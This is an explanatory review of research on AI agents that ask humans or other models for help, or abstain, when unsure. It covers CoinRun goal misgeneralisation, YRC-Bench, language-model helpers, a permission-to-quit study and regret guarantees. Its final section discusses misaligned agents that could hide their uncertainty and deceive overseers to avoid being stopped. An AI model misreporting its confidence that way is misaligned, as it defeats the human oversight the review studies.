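An agent can also give up control on its own initiative. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* proposes training agents to recognise when they are unsure or out of distribution, and to ask a person or a more capable program for help. In his example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface finds a vase in the way. The training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or unimportant, so the robot needs outside information to choose.

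### Budget, helper, handover and waiting

An agent's query budget is the limit on how often it may ask for help. Suppose 1,000 shop agents each handle 200 customers a day and ask for help with 2% of them. Employees then receive 4,000 questions a day. At three minutes each, answering them takes 200 hours, a full working day for 25 people.

Asking for help only works if the helper does better than the agent in the situations that prompt a request. If the agent asks for help with a new payment tool, for example, an employee who knows the refund rules well may know nothing about the tool.

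The builder also decides how long the helper stays in control. Supplying a single action takes little of the helper's time, but the agent may make the same mistake at the next step. Keeping the helper in control until the task ends avoids this but takes more of their time. While waiting for help, the agent can pause or run a fallback policy.

### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin without hitting an enemy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always against the right-hand wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents tended to run past it to the wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

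In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help would correct the mistake. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. Then they ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever its uncertainty or anomaly score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step. A run earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and nothing otherwise. Asking for help did not lower the score, so they compared methods that asked for help on the same share of steps.

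Five of the methods measured how unsure the agent was about its action, for example by the entropy of its action probabilities. Two others used Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map familiar data into a small sphere and scores new data by their distance from the sphere's centre. One applied it to the screen and the other to the agent's activations. In the simplest method, the agent asked for help with the same probability at every step.

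| Method | Reward for the same amount of help | When the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the action | Better than no help, but well below random asking | Mostly after reaching the right-hand wall |
| Deep SVDD on the screen | Slightly better than action uncertainty | Not reported |
| Deep SVDD on activations | About the same as random asking | Throughout the level, with no link to the coin |

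The thresholds for action uncertainty were percentiles of the training scores. A threshold that would have made the agent ask for help on 20% of training steps also made it ask on about 20% of test steps, so overall the agent was hardly less confident when the coin was in the wrong place.

Trinh and colleagues then checked whether a better rule was possible. They trained two networks directly on levels with moved coins to decide when the expert should act. A deployed agent could not use this method, because its builder would need the unfamiliar levels in advance. Both networks beat every other method and the expert playing alone. The network that took the screen as input gave the expert control on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and on no steps with the coin out of view. The network that took the agent's activations as input did so on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% with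 it out of view. This second network had learned to give the expert control near ledges, where many coins lay, so that the expert would choose the jump.

### Why the detectors missed it

Suppose a coin covers 16 of the screen's 4,096 pixels. Moving the coin changes at most 32 pixels, less than 1% of the image, while a new background can change nearly the whole image. A detector that measures how much an image differs from familiar ones will therefore give an unusual background a higher anomaly score than a misplaced coin.

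Reading the agent's activations does not solve this. In training, running to the right earned the reward whether or not the agent could recognise a coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the activations probably do not represent the coin. If so, no detector that reads only the activations can tell that the coin has moved. The agent's confidence does not help either, because the agent still rates running right as highly as before.

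A forward model would probably miss the change too, because the physics are the same and a coin stays still from one frame to the next whether it is in the middle of a level or at the wall.

More varied training helps if the builder knows what will vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in it. But asking for help is meant for changes the builder did not think of.

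### Asking after a long time without success

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues continued this work in a 2026 paper, which was still under submission when Plaut described its CoinRun results. In their version, the expert keeps control until the level ends. The paper also covers a maze in which a mouse has to find cheese. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the original maze test can restrict the cheese to a region around the top-right corner, so that going to the corner works as well in training as finding the cheese.

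Two simple rules did best in CoinRun. Under one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than randomly deciding whether to ask before the level began.

The heuristic ignores what is on the screen, but it responds to time. The probability that the agent has asked by step t is

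1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

With q = 0.01, the chance that the agent has asked for help at least once is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, so an agent that has run past the coin stays in the level longer and is more likely to ask. Plaut describes the rule as asking for help after working on a task for a while without solving it. Random asking, which also did well in the 2024 study, is almost the same rule. The main difference is how long the expert stays in control.

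Run length was also a strong signal of failure for the simulated robot arms that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested, but in both settings it is slow to reveal a problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes that a monitor must watch a robot for longer to detect a lack of progress than to catch erratic movements. The delay is harmless in CoinRun because standing at the wall carries no penalty. Plaut acknowledges this and suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. The shop agent that refunds €4,000 finishes as quickly as one that refunds €40, so a rule based on time would not help it.

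The gains were also small. Average rewards in the published CoinRun plot range from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so an agent without help still collected the coin in about four out of five levels. This was presumably because the coin was often on the agent's path to the wall.

### YRC-Bench

One game is a narrow basis for choosing a rule. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built YRC-Bench to compare rules across many tasks. The name stands for "yield and request control", because the agent decides at every step whether to hand control to an expert or take it back. At each step with the expert in control, the reward is

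r = R − α · R̄

where R is the ordinary reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α sets the price of help. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, each step of help costs 0.1 points, so 20 steps cost 2. With α = 1, an agent that always asks ends up with about zero. The benchmark tests several prices and combines the results into one score.

The agent has no access to the expert before the test, so its builder needs another way to set the threshold. Danesh and colleagues train a weak copy of the agent on only a few of the training tasks. They then run the copy on the full set of training tasks, with the original agent acting as its expert, and keep the threshold that works best. A shop could similarly use an older or smaller model as the weak copy. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on unfamiliar tasks, and the researchers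 left out environments where they could not make a suitable copy.

The comparison covered 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a rate chosen with the weak copy, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the agent's action scores clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments. Deep SVDD was the only dedicated OOD detector tested, so the results are weak evidence about detectors such as PEDM.

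Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test improved results only slightly in most environments, but replacing the rule with a network trained on the test tasks improved them substantially in ten environments. A single threshold on a single score therefore seems too simple for deciding when to ask for help. Among these networks, those given the raw observation did better in 15 environments than those given only the agent's internal data, which fits the CoinRun finding.

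All the experts were programs that answered immediately, with a fixed penalty for each request. Danesh and colleagues note that people vary more, and that the burden of interrupting them changes with the situation.

### Language models as helpers

An agent can ask a language model for help without interrupting a person. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that cross a frozen lake, represented as a grid with holes in the ice. At each step, their program runs the agent's network 100 times with random units switched off, then adds the disagreement between runs to the average uncertainty within individual runs. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the language model receives a description of the nearby squares and the agent's suggested move, then chooses the move.

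The sum of the disagreement between runs and their average uncertainty can be the same whether the agent doesn't know which move is right or either move would do. If half the runs are certain that the agent should go up and half are certain that it should go down, the disagreement is 0.69 and the average uncertainty is 0. If every run gives both moves a probability of 0.5, the disagreement is 0 and the average uncertainty is 0.69. In the second case, the two routes may be equally good, and asking for help would then waste the helper's time.

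On new maps of the size used in training, the agents reached the goal in 79% to 93% of runs, and no language model raised that rate by more than one percentage point. The agents consulted the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, on 24% to 58% of steps, and it almost always agreed with them.

The results were very different when agents that had trained on 8×8 maps had to cross smaller ones. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal, with the size of the language model in billions of parameters:

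| Map | Agent alone | 1.5B helper | 14B helper | 32B helper | 72B helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0% | 37% | 7% | 95% | 95% |
| 5×5 | 1% | 23% | 1% | 87% | 86% |
| 6×6 | 0% | 11% | 1% | 69% | 75% |
| 7×7 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 58% | 68% |

The helper's competence determined the outcome, and it did not rise steadily with model size. The uncertainty threshold made no difference in this test because the agent asked for help on every step with every helper. Asking every time may have been correct, since the whole map was unfamiliar, but it meant the language model effectively controlled the agent throughout.

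Monteiro and colleagues attribute the success to combining the agent with the helper, because language models alone nearly always failed on test maps of the same sizes as the training maps. For the transfer to smaller maps, they report no run with a language model alone, which would show whether suggestions from an agent that never reaches the goal help at all.

A poor helper can still be useful in training. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an expert that never crossed the paper's version of the lake, because it planned routes close to the holes and ignored slipping. A learner that could depart from the expert's advice reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes. An agent that hands over control to such an expert in deployment cannot override its mistakes.

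Wu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for agents that operate phones. When GEM, their distance-based detector, flagged a step, GPT-4o chose the action in place of the smaller model. The share of correct steps rose from 49.38% to 58.78%. The share of correct clicks rose from 45.14% to 55.40%, but scrolling did not improve.

The test mixed familiar steps from the AITZ dataset with steps from the OS-Kairos dataset, and GEM had separated the two perfectly in the main experiment, so sending every OS-Kairos step to GPT-4o would probably have given the same gain without a detector. The published comparison also leaves out two baselines, choosing the same number of steps at random, which was a strong baseline in CoinRun, and using GPT-4o on every step.

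### Permission to quit

When no helper is available, the agent can simply stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this with 12 language models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks that require tools. Each model did every task three times: with the usual instructions, with an added sentence saying that it could quit at any time, and with a detailed list of situations in which it must quit. The list covered cases where the agent could not rule out negative consequences, or needed more information to act safely. Another language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut gives the average changes:

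| Added instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Detailed list | +0.40 | −0.03 |

With the detailed list, safety scores rose by 13% of the scale and helpfulness scores fell by 1%. An agent that quit every task would have scored low on helpfulness, so the models must have continued with most of the useful work. Safety scores for the Gemini, Claude and GPT models rose by 0.64 on average, more than for the open models, though some of them also lost more helpfulness.

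This method needs no OOD detector, reference data or threshold, and it works with closed models. It also applies to familiar dangers, such as a routine request to delete files, which a novelty detector would not flag. But it depends on the agent noticing the risk, so it would not prevent the shop agent's cents-and-euros error.

The experiment does not show that quitting caused the improvement, because the detailed list also includes an instruction to think about consequences. Plaut says the team plans to test a safety instruction that does not mention quitting. The results come from a single benchmark, with a language model as the judge.

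### What theory can guarantee

An agent that learns by trial and error can't learn to avoid an irreparable mistake without making it. Plaut illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that guesses will choose the wrong action half the time, whatever its learning method. It can avoid that risk by asking a single question of someone who knows the answer.

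Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell developed this idea in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Plaut credits the general theorem for Markov decision processes to a follow-up by the same three researchers and Juan Liévano-Karim. In their model, the agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but when its current state is too unlike any it has seen, it asks a mentor to show it what to do.

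The theorem concerns two quantities over a run of T steps. Q(T) is the number of questions, and the regret R(T) is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. There is an algorithm for which

Q(T)/T → 0 and R(T)/T → 0 as T grows

The agent therefore asks less often over time, while its average reward approaches the mentor's. If the number of questions grew like √T, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The result holds even if the agent can never restart after a mistake, which makes it harder to achieve. A 1% chance of an early mistake that lowers the reward by 1 point at every later step adds about 0.01 × T to the regret. This grows in proportion to T, so the algorithm has to make such mistakes ever less likely over longer runs.

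The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **A mentor answers whenever the agent asks.** Without one, Heaven or Hell is a coin toss again. The agent also does only about as well as its mentor, including the mentor's errors.
- **Knowledge carries over between similar states.** Plaut calls this local generalisation. Without it, the right action in one state gives no information about the next, and the agent must either keep asking or take a chance.
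- **The agent measures similarity perfectly.** Plaut calls this unrealistic, because real detectors make errors.
- **The problem is simple enough to learn.** The theorem uses standard conditions from learning theory that limit how complicated the right behaviour can be.

CoinRun shows how local generalisation can fail in practice. A screen with the coin in the middle is very close in pixels to the same screen without it, but the right action may be different. An agent that measured similarity in pixels would treat the state as familiar and not ask for help. Plaut replies that a better description of the state would place such cases far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to recognise unfamiliar states, not the description itself. He leaves open whether ordinary OOD detectors provide this, and the CoinRun results suggest that the ones tested there do not.

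Sarah Liaw and Plaut (2026) removed the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. The agent either acts or abstains, and abstaining always earns 0. Acting is known to be good in a fully familiar state, and the reward can change only at a limited rate as states become less familiar. Suppose acting earns 1 in the familiar state and the reward can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance from it. The worst possible reward is then 0 at distance 0.5 and −5 at distance 3. The algorithm tries acting in nearby states, stops where the results are bad, and always abstains far away. Its average reward approaches the best possible average as the run gets longer.

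The guarantee depends on that limit on how fast rewards can fall, so it fails if a harmless state can lie right beside a disastrous one. It also assumes each state is an independent draw from the same distribution. An agent's actions usually affect its next state, so this assumption is strong for a robot, though perhaps reasonable for separate customer requests.

### Scarce helpers and agents that hide their doubts

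People may have too little time to answer, as in the shop with 4,000 questions a day. Plaut accepts that asking becomes impractical when there are too many agents for each supervisor, but argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure to lead companies to do so anyway, which is one reason he studies agents that abstain without help. He also argues that waiting for requests takes much less of people's time than watching every action.

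Help can also come too late. Plaut proposes that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy while it waits, which works only if that behavior stays safe until help arrives.

A more basic objection is that an agent with the wrong goals may not cooperate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that more capable systems could pursue such goals more effectively and systematically deceive the people and mechanisms that oversee them. An agent that expects a supervisor to stop it has a reason to claim certainty. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. But he intends the method to be part of training, so that the agent remains unsure of its true objective and benefits from asking, rather than a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment.

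As in the off-switch game, this works only if the agent is uncertain. Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training had made it uncertain that the wall was the goal, so it ran past the coin without asking for help, even though it had no motive to deceive anyone. A builder who relies on Plaut's reply should therefore withhold some ambiguous situations from training and measure how often the agent asks for help in them before doing any harm.
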